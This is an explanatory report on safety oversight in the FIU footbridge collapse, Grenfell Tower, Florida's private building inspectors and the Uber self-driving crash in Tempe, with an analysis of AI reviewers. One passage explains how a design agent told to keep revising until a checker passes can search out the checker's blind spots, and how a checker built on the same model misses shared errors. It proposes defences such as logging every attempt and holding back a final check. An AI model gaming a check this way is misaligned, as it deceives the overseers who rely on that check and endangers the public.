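Florida International University (FIU) was building the bridge over SW 8th Street, an eight-lane state road, to connect its campus with the city of Sweetwater. The contractor, Munilla Construction Management (MCM), cast the 174-foot main span beside the road, and a transport crew moved it into place on 10 March 2018. At about 1:46 p.m. on 15 March, the span collapsed, killing a worker and five people in vehicles and injuring ten others. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport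 accidents, attributed the collapse to errors in the calculations for one joint (*Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street, Miami, Florida, March 15, 2018*, 2019).

### The joint between members 11 and 12

A typical truss bridge has a row of slanting members along each side. This one had a single row down the middle, made of concrete, so if one member failed, the whole span could collapse. In the OSHA report *Investigation of March 15, 2018 Pedestrian Bridge Collapse at Florida International University*, Ayub (2019) notes that FIU's design criteria had preferred steel and advised against members of this kind. The selection committee chose the concrete design mainly for its looks.

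At the north end, a slanting member (number 11) came down to the deck at about 32 degrees and met an upright (number 12). Member 11 pushed both downwards and outwards, towards the end of the bridge. The crew had cast the deck before the members, so member 11 could slide along the seam where it met the deck. Steel bars crossing the seam resisted the slide, as did the downward part of the load, which pressed the two surfaces together.

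Engineers compare the outward push, increased by safety factors (the demand), with the joint's ability to resist it (the capacity). The bridge's designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, calculated the capacity in kips (thousands of pounds) as 0.9 × (60A + P), where A is the area of the steel bars in square inches and P is the clamping force. The Federal Highway Administration later repeated the calculation for the NTSB.

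| Joint 11/12 | FIGG's design | Federal check |
|---|---|---|
| Steel across the seam (A) | 4.8 sq in | 4.8 sq in |
| Clamping force (P) | 1,233 kips | 967 kips |
| Capacity | 1,369 kips | 1,130 kips |
| Demand | 978 kips | 1,806 to 1,846 kips |
| Demand as a share of capacity | 71% | 160 to 163% |

FIGG overestimated the clamping force because it added 25 percent to the bridge's weight in its calculations. Designers add this margin when extra weight is a danger, but here the weight helped hold the joint together. FIGG also counted the weight of pedestrians, who would not always be there.

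Correcting this mistake alone would not have exposed the problem, because 978 is still less than 1,130. The underestimated push mattered more. FIGG had run four computer models and designed the joint from two of them. A third, which represented the finished bridge, gave a push of 1,990 kips. FIGG may have thought that figure irrelevant because a tower and a second span would eventually take much of the force. But the joint had to hold on its own until MCM had built them. At the upper end of the same slanting member, FIGG designed for 133 kips, but the third model gave 2,077. The NTSB could not determine why FIGG did not use the higher figures.

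The joint needed about 18 square inches of steel. It stood for a while with 4.8 because the figures in the table include safety margins and because member 12 acted as a prop.

### A review that left out the joints

Florida required an independent engineering firm to check a bridge this unusual, using the firm's own methods. FIGG planned to have another of its own offices do the check until the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) insisted on an outside firm in June 2016.

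One bidder, Louis Berger, offered a "very thorough" review for $110,000 over ten weeks. After two other firms bid $85,000 and $63,000, it agreed to do the same work for $61,000 in seven weeks. Its engineer modelled only the finished bridge. He did not check the joints or the stages of construction, and the span fell during one of those stages. He told investigators he had suggested analysing the joints, but that the budget and time did not allow it. Louis Berger still sealed letters certifying that the plans complied with state and federal requirements.

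The firm was not qualified for the job either. In 2013, FDOT had turned down the firm's application for this class of work because its engineers lacked the required experience. FDOT's website mistakenly listed the firm as qualified, and FIGG relied on the listing. FDOT accepted the sealed letters without checking its own records.

FIU had an outside engineer's signature, but that engineer lacked the required qualification and knew nothing about the joint that failed. FDOT's manual called for a comprehensive check but did not expressly mention joints. The NTSB recommended adding them, which would make it harder for a reviewer to leave them out to save money.

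### Nineteen days of cracks

On 24 February, workers removing the supports in the casting yard heard a loud crack. They found a break in the concrete where member 11 met the deck. The inspection firm, Bolton, Perez and Associates, sent photographs and asked whether the engineers had expected the break. FIGG replied on 7 March that the labels were unclear and that it expected MCM to seal the cracks. When Bolton, Perez had reported smaller cracks earlier, FIGG had advised against marking the concrete with a pen because it would leave a stain.

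Member 11 contained two steel rods, which the crew had tightened for the move. After the crew released them on 10 March, the cracks grew much worse. On 12 March MCM emailed photographs to FIGG and described some of the cracks as "rather large and/or of concern". FIGG answered the next morning that it did not see a safety issue. That evening it recommended tightening the rods again, reasoning that this would return the bridge to its earlier condition.

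The NTSB found this reasoning wrong. Tightening could not repair broken concrete or stretched steel, and because the member sloped, it added 1.6 pounds of outward push for every pound of clamping. The engineer of record did not regard the tightening as a design change, so nobody reviewed it independently.

The engineer of record examined the cracks from a lift at about 8 a.m. on 15 March and said they looked worse than in the photographs. At 9 a.m. he told a meeting of all five organisations that his analysis had not reproduced the damage and that there was no safety concern. According to the minutes kept by Bolton, Perez, its staff told the meeting that the cracks were growing longer every day. FIGG's version of the minutes records "only small changes". The cracks were more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept in reinforced concrete.

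Workers began tightening the rods around noon. A Bolton, Perez employee stood on the deck to watch the cracks and did not see them grow. The crew was on the last step when the joint burst.

### Five organisations that could have acted

| Organisation | Its power | What it did on 15 March |
|---|---|---|
| FIGG, engineer of record | Responsible for engineering decisions that affect public safety, which the NTSB took to include closing the road | Said there was no safety concern |
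| MCM, contractor | Could request lane closures, and already had permission to close two lanes | Went ahead with the tightening |
| Bolton, Perez, inspector | Could close the road, acting together with FDOT and FIU | Asked for a written plan and sent two people to watch |
| FIU, owner | Could suspend the work | Relied on its consultants, as it had no licensed engineers on staff |
| FDOT, road owner | Could close the road outright | Its representative phoned the state's structural engineers after the meeting, but the person he wanted was unavailable |

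Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, wrote in a separate statement that every organisation seems to have reasoned that if the engineer of record approved, the bridge must be safe, and any failure would be his fault. A signature that makes one person responsible can lead everyone else to stop thinking, and in Miami the others accepted the engineer's word at a meeting without even requiring his seal.

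Ayub judged the inspector, Bolton, Perez, and the contractor, MCM, more harshly than they judged themselves. Bolton, Perez's contract required it to use its own professional judgement, and MCM had long experience with concrete, so Ayub thought both should have called for closing the road whatever FIGG said. The NTSB blamed them too, but noted that Bolton, Perez could not close the road on its own.

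One subcontractor, Structural Technologies, which was to tighten the rods, objected in writing on 14 March that the engineer needed to analyse the bridge before any more work. MCM replied that Structural Technologies had misunderstood, because FIGG had already confirmed that the cracks were not a safety issue.

The NTSB recommended replacing this discretion with a duty. When structural cracks first appear, the engineer of record, the inspector, the builder or the local agency would have to close the bridge and the road, then support the whole span. This is a clear improvement, but any of the four might wait for another to act, so naming one would be safer.

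The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and its reports cannot be used in lawsuits for damages. OSHA proposed fines totalling $86,658 against five companies. MCM filed for bankruptcy in 2019, and insurers agreed to pay the victims and their families up to about $103 million. The Federal Highway Administration barred FIGG from federally funded projects until 2029, which was probably a heavier punishment for a bridge designer than any OSHA fine. A government could impose the same kind of ban on an AI company that has no licence to revoke.

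### What an AI reviewer would have added

An AI agent could probably have caught the design error. A bridge is far more complicated than Wilke's shelf bracket, but the calculation for a single joint fits on one page. The agent might not have needed its own model, since the results from FIGG's own models differed by a factor of 15 at the upper end of member 11. Louis Berger's engineer said he lacked the time to check the joints and the construction stages, and an agent could have done those checks faster.

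The agent would have been less reliable at predicting where the bridge would break. By the federal figures, the joint at the south end was even more overloaded than the one that failed, with more than twice the force it could resist. It held because a thicker concrete beam there added strength that the calculation left out. But a warning about the wrong joint would still have been a reason not to put the span over a road.

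An AI agent instructed to review the finished bridge might also have left out the stages that Louis Berger did. The company selling the agent would still worry about losing business, because a design firm that chooses and pays for its own AI reviewer can switch to a more lenient one. Building inspectors paid by the builder are under similar pressure. The state could avoid this problem by running the check itself on the plans that designers already submit.

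Once the span was in place, an agent could have tracked the cracks. Ayub found that FIGG's engineers assumed in their analysis on 13 and 14 March that the cracks were not getting longer. Dated photographs from a fixed camera would have shown the cracks lengthening. A camera might have helped less in the final hours, because the inspector watching from the deck saw nothing change.

The agent would have had no power to close the road, so MCM could have answered its warning and the one from Structural Technologies with the same email. Florida's transport department could let an AI order a temporary closure. Only a named engineer could lift it, after filing a calculation that explained the cracks. FIGG could not have filed one that morning, because it did not know what had caused them.

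Concrete often cracks harmlessly, and drivers would not tolerate an AI that closed a main road over every hairline crack. A closure rule based on crack depth would seldom apply to harmless cracks, and it would have applied at least two days before the collapse. Florida's specifications generally treat cracks deeper than half an inch as structural, and photographs from 13 March show cracks three to four inches deep. Cameras are poor at measuring depth, so a worker would still have to put a probe into the crack.

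### The team leader at the bridge

The National Bridge Inspection Standards cover highway bridges in service and would not have applied to FIU's unfinished footbridge. They too followed a collapse. On 15 December 1967 the Silver Bridge, which crossed the Ohio River at Point Pleasant, West Virginia, fell during the evening rush and killed 46 people. One steel link in a suspension chain had broken at a crack about a tenth of an inch deep. Congress called for national standards the following year, and the first ones appeared in 1971.

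The standards put a team leader in charge of each inspection, and the report must identify that person. To qualify, a licensed engineer needs six months of bridge inspection experience. People without a licence need two years of experience if they have an engineering degree and have passed the fundamentals examination, four years if they have an associate's degree, or five years if they have no degree. All candidates must pass an approved training course. The 2022 revision of the *National Bridge Inspection Standards* added compulsory refresher training and a registry of certified inspectors.

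The revision also changed what the team leader must do on site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Inspection procedures* (2013) required a qualified team leader "at the bridge at all times" during the main types of inspection, so a leader who was there but took no part arguably complied. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of the regulations, requires a leader who is at the bridge and "actively participates in the inspection at all times".

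As Samsami found, the standards do not mention AI. They do not mention drones or automation either, and the word "remote" appears once, in a definition of probability. Neither the standards nor the EU's high-risk list covers software that assesses bridges, so the main limit on that software is what the rules require a person to do.

Under this rule, a drone may photograph the underside of a deck, and software may mark and measure the cracks, as long as the team leader is there, takes part and is responsible for the report. Cameras and sensors may also monitor a bridge between inspections, because the rule applies only during them. But a company could not fly a drone over a bridge, have an AI rate the footage in another city and call the result a routine inspection. Drone pictures also could not replace the close examination of steel members whose failure could bring a bridge down, which inspectors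 must do from within arm's length.

The presence rule also omits damage inspections, which follow events such as floods and collisions, so a drone could go first when a bridge may be too dangerous to walk on. It does not cover service inspections either. These lighter checks, required when routine inspections are more than four years apart, still need people with general knowledge of bridges, but an AI could do much of the looking.

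### How well software finds cracks

Published accuracy figures depend heavily on the test. In 2017 Cha, Choi and Büyüköztürk trained a neural network on 40,000 small image tiles of concrete, and it classified tiles as cracked or uncracked with about 98 percent accuracy. One large photograph contains about 320 such tiles, so a 2 percent error rate means about six mistakes per photograph. A drone survey with 1,000 photographs would produce more than 6,000 mistakes.

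Flotzinger, Rösch and Braml set a harder test in 2024 with dacl10k, a collection of 9,920 photographs from real bridge inspections. The software had to outline 12 kinds of damage and six kinds of bridge part. The score was the area marked by both the software and the human labellers, divided by the area marked by either, so a perfect match would score 1. Their best model averaged 0.42. This is a long way from 98 percent, though newer models may well do better, and software can find a crack without tracing its edges exactly.

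Human inspectors are also an imperfect standard. In a 2001 study for the Federal Highway Administration, 49 state inspectors rated the same bridges on the official 0-to-9 scale. The researchers estimated that only 68 percent of ratings fall within one point of the average. An AI that always gave the same photograph the same rating would be more consistent, but that rating could be wrong every time.

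Neither image test included judging what the cracks meant. Everyone at the Miami meeting had seen the cracks, and the error was in judging them. An image model that outlined each one perfectly would have added little unless it also accounted for the member having no backup.

### Does being there make a bridge safer?

The evidence for the presence rule is mixed. The crack in the Silver Bridge was inside a joint, and inspectors could not have seen it without taking the joint apart. In Miami, the engineer of record looked at the cracks from a few feet away, saw that they were worse than in the pictures, and still let the work go on.

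The case of the Hernando de Soto Bridge, which carries Interstate 40 over the Mississippi at Memphis, supports both sides of the argument over whether an inspector must be there. In May 2021 an inspector at the bridge found a steel beam almost completely broken and called emergency services to get the traffic off. Arkansas's transport department later said that a consultant's drone video from 2019 already showed damage in the same place. The department dismissed an employee who had missed it in the on-site inspections of 2019 and 2020.

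An inspector at the bridge can scrape off rust, tap concrete and listen for a hollow sound, or climb back for a second look. Someone reviewing footage cannot. An inspector who sees a broken beam can have traffic stopped within minutes, while a reviewer might not open the files until a month later. But being there does not guarantee that the inspector pays attention, and software that examines every frame is better suited to that part of the job.

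The software and the inspection team would work best together if the software finished its analysis before the team left the bridge. It could compare the day's photographs with those from the last inspection and give the team leader a list of places to check by hand. The present rule allows this. A sensible amendment would require the leader to record what they found at each place, so that the record would show who was responsible if a warning was ignored.

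## Private building inspectors: Grenfell Tower and Florida

The firm that designed the Miami footbridge also hired the engineers who checked it, for a little over half their original asking price. Owners of ordinary buildings in England and Florida can also choose and pay their own inspectors. Companies selling AI inspection would enter this market, and its history suggests how builders would use AI inspection.

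The inspectors responsible for Grenfell Tower worked for the local council, but competition from private firms had changed their job as well.

### Grenfell Tower

In the early hours of 14 June 2017, a fridge-freezer caught fire in a fourth-floor flat in Grenfell Tower, a 24-storey block of council housing in west London. The fire spread up the outside of the building, and 72 people died. A refurbishment completed in 2016 had covered the tower in aluminium panels with a core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns fiercely, and most of the insulation behind them was also combustible.

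In its final report, published in September 2024, the public inquiry found that the architect (Studio E), the main contractor (Rydon) and the cladding contractor (Harley) had each assumed that someone else was responsible for fire safety. The fire engineers, Exova, had written that the refurbishment would not worsen the spread of fire on the outside, and that a later version of their report would confirm this. They never produced that version, and the project went ahead without it. Unlike the tenants, these firms could have checked one another's work.

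They also relied on product certificates. The British Board of Agrément, a private body that certifies construction products, had issued a reassuring certificate for the panels. Arconic, which made the panels, knew from its own tests that they burned much worse when folded into hanging trays, as Harley used them at Grenfell, but did not tell the Board. The inquiry blamed Arconic for concealing the danger and criticised the Board for failing to manage the conflict between pleasing the manufacturers who paid it and protecting the people who relied on its certificates.

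The council's building control department had to check the work against the building regulations. It did not properly examine the design or the materials, and it certified the finished job. It had the power to refuse certification but didn't know enough about the cladding to do so.

The inquiry traced part of the problem to competition for clients. Since the 1980s, English builders have been able to choose between the council and a private inspector. According to the Building Control Independent Panel (2026), which the government set up on the inquiry's recommendation, the inquiry found that private inspectors had a commercial incentive to win and keep clients, and that competition gave councils a similar one. Many in the industry had come to treat building control as a source of advice. The Grenfell inspectors had a further conflict of interest because the council that employed them also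 owned the tower.

### What the Building Safety Act changed

Parliament responded with the Building Safety Act 2022. Regulations made under it place duties on the people and companies behind almost all building work in England. They include the client who commissions the work, a principal designer who must plan and coordinate the design so that the building will comply, and a principal contractor who must do the same for construction. If the principal designer or contractor is a company, it must designate a human being to manage the role. Breaking the building regulations can now lead to two years in prison.

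Stricter rules apply to higher-risk buildings, which are those at least 18 metres or seven storeys tall with two or more homes. (Hospitals and care homes of that height also count while they are being designed and built.) The client can't choose the inspector for these buildings. The Building Safety Regulator, a new public body, controls them through three gateways:

1. At the planning stage, the developer has to show that it has thought about fire safety.
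2. Before construction starts, the regulator has to approve the design.
3. Before anyone moves in, the regulator has to accept the finished building.

The second and third gateways are hold points like Seattle's, except that Seattle's inspectors come while the building is going up.

The Act also requires every building inspector, public or private, to register with the regulator and show competence. Only individuals can register as inspectors, and building control bodies must use them to check plans and inspect sites. Software could therefore do much of an English inspector's reading but could not replace the inspector.

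Once people live in a higher-risk building, responsibility passes to an accountable person, usually the company that owns or must repair the structure and common parts. It must assess the risks of fire and structural failure, take reasonable steps to control them, and report serious incidents to the regulator. A landlord could use an AI agent to watch the alarms and book repairs but would still hold these duties.

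### England in late 2026

The second gateway soon became a bottleneck. The regulator has 12 weeks to decide on a new tower, but for a long time it routinely took much longer. By June 2026 it was approving homes faster than new applications arrived and had decided schemes covering nearly 15,000 homes in 12 weeks, according to Construction Enquirer's *BSR turns the tide as approvals outpace new home applications* (2026). In July, the same outlet's *London house building stirs as national starts slide again* (2026) described London's strongest recovery in house building since the bottleneck eased.

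The UK government is also reorganising the regulators. Its *Progress report September 2026* (2026) records that in June the Building Safety Regulator finished moving out of the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace-safety authority. The Building Safety Regulator is to become the core of a single construction regulator covering buildings, products and professions. Parliament must still pass a law for this, and Jessica Tresham, a partner at the law firm Gowling WLG, expects nothing to begin before 2028.

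The inquiry also wanted the single regulator to certify construction products. The government refused, saying that issuing certificates would give the regulator its own conflict of interest. The government proposes to license the private certifiers instead.

The inquiry also recommended two measures that would affect a contractor that lets an AI run a site. Principal contractors on higher-risk buildings would need a licence, which the regulator could withdraw. One of the contractor's directors or senior managers would also have to give a personal undertaking to take all reasonable care that the finished building is safe. If software had replaced Metron's foreman, prosecutors would have had to look further up the company for a person at fault. A signed undertaking would identify that person before work began.

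Neither recommendation is law yet. The government accepted both in full, but in September it was still developing the licensing scheme and considering "a range of options" for making senior people accountable. It is also reconsidering its plan to require a similar statement from the principal designer's senior manager, because the industry has already had to absorb many changes.

Official plans for AI are modest. Tresham reports that the government intends to use AI and automation to help prioritise applications. An AI used this way would not sign off any applications, but it could still affect safety if the regulator's staff spent less time on those it ranked as simple.

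### The buildings where clients still choose

The Act left the old market in place for most buildings, so clients can choose among nearly 250 councils and about 80 private firms. The panel's chair, Judith Hackitt, wrote that nobody designing a system from scratch would let builders choose their own regulator.

The evidence behind this verdict is mostly testimony from inspectors and the industry, but it is consistent. A private inspector who finds a serious breach cannot order the builder to stop and has to hand the project back to the council. This loses the firm a client, and the panel heard that some firms put it off. Councils have the power to enforce the rules but often lack the staff or the willingness to go to court. Some firms also underprice the work and then inspect too little.

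In 2012 and 2013 the government abolished several rules that made builders notify the council at key stages. The panel heard of houses that nobody inspected until they were complete, when structural defects were already hidden. It asked the government to consider compulsory inspections for common types of building, at stages such as foundations, drainage and key structural points. It also proposed giving private inspectors the power to issue stop notices.

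England is also about 2,000 inspectors short, and another 1,500 are likely to retire by 2035. This shortage is probably the strongest practical argument for AI in building control. An agent that compared every photograph of a foundation with the drawings would be better than no inspection, even if it missed a lot.

### Florida's private providers

Florida has gone further than England in letting owners replace the public inspector. Under the Florida Statutes' *Alternative plans review and inspection* (2026), better known as section 553.791, an owner may hire a private provider to review the plans, inspect the work, or both. The provider must be a licensed engineer, a licensed architect or a licensed building code administrator. (Inspectors with a lesser certificate can inspect small home extensions and alterations.)

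Suppose a developer wants to build a $40 million apartment block and hires a private provider for all plan review and inspections. The person who reviews the plans swears an affidavit that they did so, that they hold the right licence, and that the plans comply with the building code, all "to the best of the private provider's knowledge and belief". The city then has ten business days to point out missing paperwork. If it doesn't reply in time, the law treats the permit as approved.

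During construction, the provider or a licensed employee inspects each phase and posts a pass or a fail. They must reinspect any failed work before the crew covers it up. When construction ends, the provider certifies under oath that the building matches the approved plans and the code. The city then has ten business days to issue the certificate of occupancy or identify a gap in the paperwork. If it does neither, the owner gets the certificate automatically.

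The city's building official has little say in any of this. The official may not review the plans for compliance with the building code, and may inspect work that the provider has passed only with knowledge that the provider skipped a required inspection. City staff can audit each firm up to four times a year, with five business days' notice, but only to confirm that the affidavit and inspection records exist. The official keeps the power to stop work that poses an immediate threat to the public. (The statute isn't entirely consistent. If the provider is an engineer or architect and seals the affidavit, another subsection lets the official refuse the permit by listing the exact violations, which would be hard to do without reading the plans.)

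The law also gives commercial owners a financial reason to use a private provider. If the provider does both jobs, the city must cut its permit fee by at least half or lose the right to charge any fee for the project. The Town of Lake Park's *HB 803 as it relates to PRIVATE PROVIDERS*, a guide to the 2026 amendments, lists this discount among the main changes. Lake Park says it already gives its own reviewers no more than five days for a first response, although speed is the usual argument for private review.

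In exchange, the provider takes on the risk. City officials are immune from claims over a provider's work, and the owner agrees to cover any that reach them. The provider's licensing board can discipline the provider, who must also carry professional liability insurance:

| Construction cost | Minimum cover per claim | Minimum total cover |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $5 million | $1 million | $2 million |
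| Over $5 million | $2 million | $4 million |

The $2 million is 5 percent of the $40 million block's construction cost. A provider whose policy pays only for claims made while it is in force must keep that policy for at least five years after the inspections. Champlain Towers South, the apartment block in Surfside, Florida, that collapsed in 2021 and killed 98 people, was 40 years old. Residents of a building with a similar hidden weakness might find that the provider had retired and the policy had lapsed decades earlier.

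### Software that reviews the plans

Florida law already lets the provider use an "automated or software-based plans review system" for single-trade reviews, which cover one kind of work, such as wiring, plumbing, a new water heater or solar panels. This permission doesn't cover structural plans for a new building, so software can't approve the apartment block's frame on the provider's behalf.

A licensed person must still swear in the affidavit that the plans "were reviewed by the affiant". A provider who only ran the software and signed would be swearing to a review that a program had done. The legislature presumably meant that running an approved kind of tool counts as reviewing, since the same subsection allows both. The Supreme Court of Missouri read "prepared" almost as broadly in *Bird*, but Bird had gone through the plans himself.

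Instead of the plans, the provider may also submit the information that the software reviewed. This hardly matters for a water heater, but if the legislature extended the permission to structural work, the city might have no drawings on file when cracks appeared.

Los Angeles uses the technology only to advise applicants. After the wildfires of January 2025, California arranged for the city and county to offer software from the Australian company Archistar that checks designs for new houses against local zoning and building codes. Owners can run it before they apply and correct what it finds. Public reviewers still decide on the permit, so they can catch violations the software misses.

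A city can easily measure from its own records whether such software saves time. The software's miss rate matters more for safety, but measuring it requires rechecking plans that the software passed. If 300 rechecked plans contained no violations, the arithmetic Tan used for planted errors would suggest that fewer than one in 100 of the plans it passes has one. Los Angeles could do this at any time, but a Florida city could not, because the statute forbids officials to repeat a provider's review and bars local governments from adopting stricter rules. Only the state legislature could order a random recheck, and it should do so before it lets software review anything structural.

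### Inspection by video

Florida providers may inspect "in person or virtually". Since July 2026, the law has expressly barred cities from banning virtual inspections unless a code prohibits them. In a typical video inspection, someone on site walks around with a phone while the inspector watches and asks to see things.

Inspection by phone video suits small jobs, where an inspector might otherwise drive for an hour to look at a water heater for five minutes. It suits reinforcing steel less well, because a floor may have thousands of bars, the person holding the phone often works for the contractor, and the inspector can't pull on a loose tie. For similar reasons, the federal bridge rules require the team leader to be at the bridge.

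An AI inspector would have the same weakness if the contractor controlled the camera, however well it analyzed the video. Two measures would partly address this: the inspector or the software could choose the spots at random during the call, so that the crew couldn't prepare them in advance, and a person could occasionally visit unannounced.

### An inspector the builder pays for

The three arrangements give the inspector different reasons to be strict.

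| | England, most buildings | England, higher-risk buildings | Florida, private provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the inspector | The client | The regulator | The owner |
| Who pays | The client | The client, through the regulator's charges | The owner |
| Who can order work to stop | The council | The regulator | The local building official |
| Who vouches for the building | The council or a private firm | The regulator | The provider's firm, under oath |

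A private provider in Florida has the same reason as a private inspector in England to keep the customer happy, but risks more by doing so, because it could lose its licence and possibly be prosecuted for a false oath. A company selling AI inspections would have just as strong a reason to please its customers, without the risk of losing a licence.

A builder could buy the most lenient software. Its leniency might be a setting, such as how wide a crack has to be before the system reports it, and the vendor could adjust it for every customer at once. But a regulator can test software far more thoroughly than it can test a person, by running thousands of known defects through the exact version on sale.

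Software also allows almost unlimited attempts. If a checker wrongly passes one flawed design in 100, and its mistakes are independent of one another, a design agent that tries 100 different flawed versions has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent, of getting at least one through. This can happen without anyone intending to cheat, because an agent told to keep revising until the check passes will search for the checker's blind spots. A human inspector would get suspicious or tired long before the hundredth version. The simplest defences are to record every attempt and to keep back a final check that the design agent can't practise on.

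A checker that runs on the same model as the design agent, as in the ammonia project, adds to the danger. If the agent leaves a dangerous error in one design in 100, a checker that misses a tenth of these errors would let through one dangerous design in 1,000. A checker that shared most of the agent's blind spots and missed 70 percent would let through seven in 1,000.

Florida bans providers from inspecting any building that they or their firm designed or built, but the ban doesn't cover AI models. A provider could check a set of plans with the same model that drew them without breaking this rule. The legislature could extend the ban to models, but providers would then have to find out which model their software uses, since software companies often build their products on another company's model.

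### Taking the choice away from the builder

The panel proposes that clients in England should no longer choose their own inspectors. New public bodies would assign an inspector to each project according to competence, capacity and risk. Until then, clients could state a preference, and the panel thinks most of the decisions could be automated using data the regulator already has. Software might therefore be choosing inspectors in England well before the law allows it to act as one. Tresham reports that the government agrees with the panel's principles and will develop the policy further.

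Good evidence for this approach comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) ran a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their emissions. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, it doesn't isolate the effect of random assignment. Emissions are also easier to remeasure than steel inside a finished floor.

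Random assignment would suit AI checkers particularly well. A regulator could approve several and pick one only after the designer had submitted the final plans, so the design agent could not practise against that checker beforehand. A purely random draw of human inspectors might assign a hospital to someone who knows only houses, which is presumably why the panel prefers to match inspectors to projects.

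Public appointment alone is a weaker safeguard. Grenfell's inspectors were public employees, and their department still failed. A public body that ran one AI checker for the whole country would have no customers to please, and it would treat similar buildings alike, as the panel wants. But the checker would have the same blind spots in every building it checked.

Using a different AI model to check the supervising model's work helps only when the error comes from the supervising model. At Grenfell, the certificate for the panels was misleading. Inspectors across England, working for different employers, had allowed the same kind of panel on hundreds of other tall buildings. An AI checker from any company might also have accepted the certificate and passed the design.

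The checker would have needed Arconic's test results to catch the problem. The inquiry recommended that manufacturers disclose a product's full testing history to the regulator and give their fire test results to anyone who asks. The government has accepted this in principle, but in September was still working on its response to a consultation on product reform. An AI agent could read a product's whole testing history in the time an inspector takes to find the certificate, which would make the disclosure rule far more useful than it would have been in 2016.

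## When a company takes the operator's place: cars, drones and ships

A Florida provider who approves a building is still a person who can lose their licence. Cars, drones and ships can now run with nobody steering them, so transport lawmakers have had to decide who is responsible when there is no licensed operator. Arizona had no such law in 2018, and prosecutors had to choose whether to charge a company or its employee.

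### The crash in Tempe

Shortly before 10 p.m. on 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe when a Volvo SUV hit and killed her. Uber had fitted the car with experimental self-driving software and was testing it on an 11.2-mile loop of city streets. Rafaela Vasquez, an Uber employee, sat behind the wheel to take over if needed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's records to reconstruct its approach, at about 44 mph.

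| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software labelled her a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It relabelled her an unknown object that would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switched back and forth between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | It labelled her a bicycle |
| 2.5 | It predicted that the bicycle would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It saw an unknown object partly in its lane and planned to steer around it |
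| 1.2 | It recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it changed the object's label, so it never detected that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber's human drivers expected such crossings because the company trained them on a closed course with motorised dummies.

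Uber had built in the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Vasquez got no alert during that second, in which the car covered about 60 feet. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent a crash, and by then it couldn't.

When the pause began, the car was about 73 feet from Herzberg. At the braking force police estimated for that car and road, it needed about 68 feet to stop. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at perhaps 15 mph instead of 39.

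Vasquez could also have stopped it. She spent about a third of the driving time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, including five of the last six seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### The safeguards Uber took away

The Volvo came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Uber switched both off whenever its software was driving, because the two sets of radar interfered with each other and the braking system had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber fixed the interference by changing its radar frequency.

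Until the autumn of 2017, Uber also put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to log unusual events on a laptop. It then gave both jobs to the driver, which let it run more cars. A tablet made the logging easier, but the driver now had to look away from the road to do it.

A camera recorded the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its ban on phones, and it retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Vasquez was not one of the 18. She had driven the loop 73 times with the software in control, and the company had given her a performance award.

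The NTSB found that people are very poor at monitoring automation for failures and get worse at it as the automation improves, which is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. With that much experience, the company could have predicted that some of its drivers would stop watching, and it had already caught 18 of them doing so.

The NTSB named Vasquez's inattention as the probable cause. It listed as contributing causes Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and failure to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's decision to cross where she did and Arizona's light regulation of testing. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager.

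### One guilty plea

The county attorney in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had worked with Uber before, so the case was passed to neighbouring Yavapai County. In March 2019 the Yavapai County attorney wrote in a one-page letter that there was "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part, but gave no reasons (Polk, 2019). Her decision removed the conflict of interest, so she sent the case back to Maricopa County to consider charges against the driver.

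Maricopa County charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge gave her three years of supervised probation. According to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023), her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program and that the show was playing on a second phone on the passenger seat. They argued that a crash was bound to happen with only one employee in the car. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez's only job was to watch the road.

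Because of the plea, no trial examined Uber's part in the death. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within weeks of the crash. A signature is supposed to make someone liable both to pay and to be punished, and in this case the company paid and its employee was punished.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) used the title phrase to describe the position she thought Vasquez was in. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the technology and its designers.

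Her main examples are older. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the operators shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. They had no direct reading of the water level in the reactor and inferred it from a tank that stayed full. News coverage concentrated on human error. When Air France Flight 447 crashed in 2009, killing 228 people, the autopilot had handed control to pilots who had little practice at flying without it. The autopilot counted as working correctly under its certification, so only the pilots could be said to have failed.

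Elish does not think this always happens. In the 1980s a software error caused the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, to give several patients massive overdoses. Blame went to the manufacturer. The technicians could not have known that anything was wrong, and investigators had spent months on the causes before the public heard about it.

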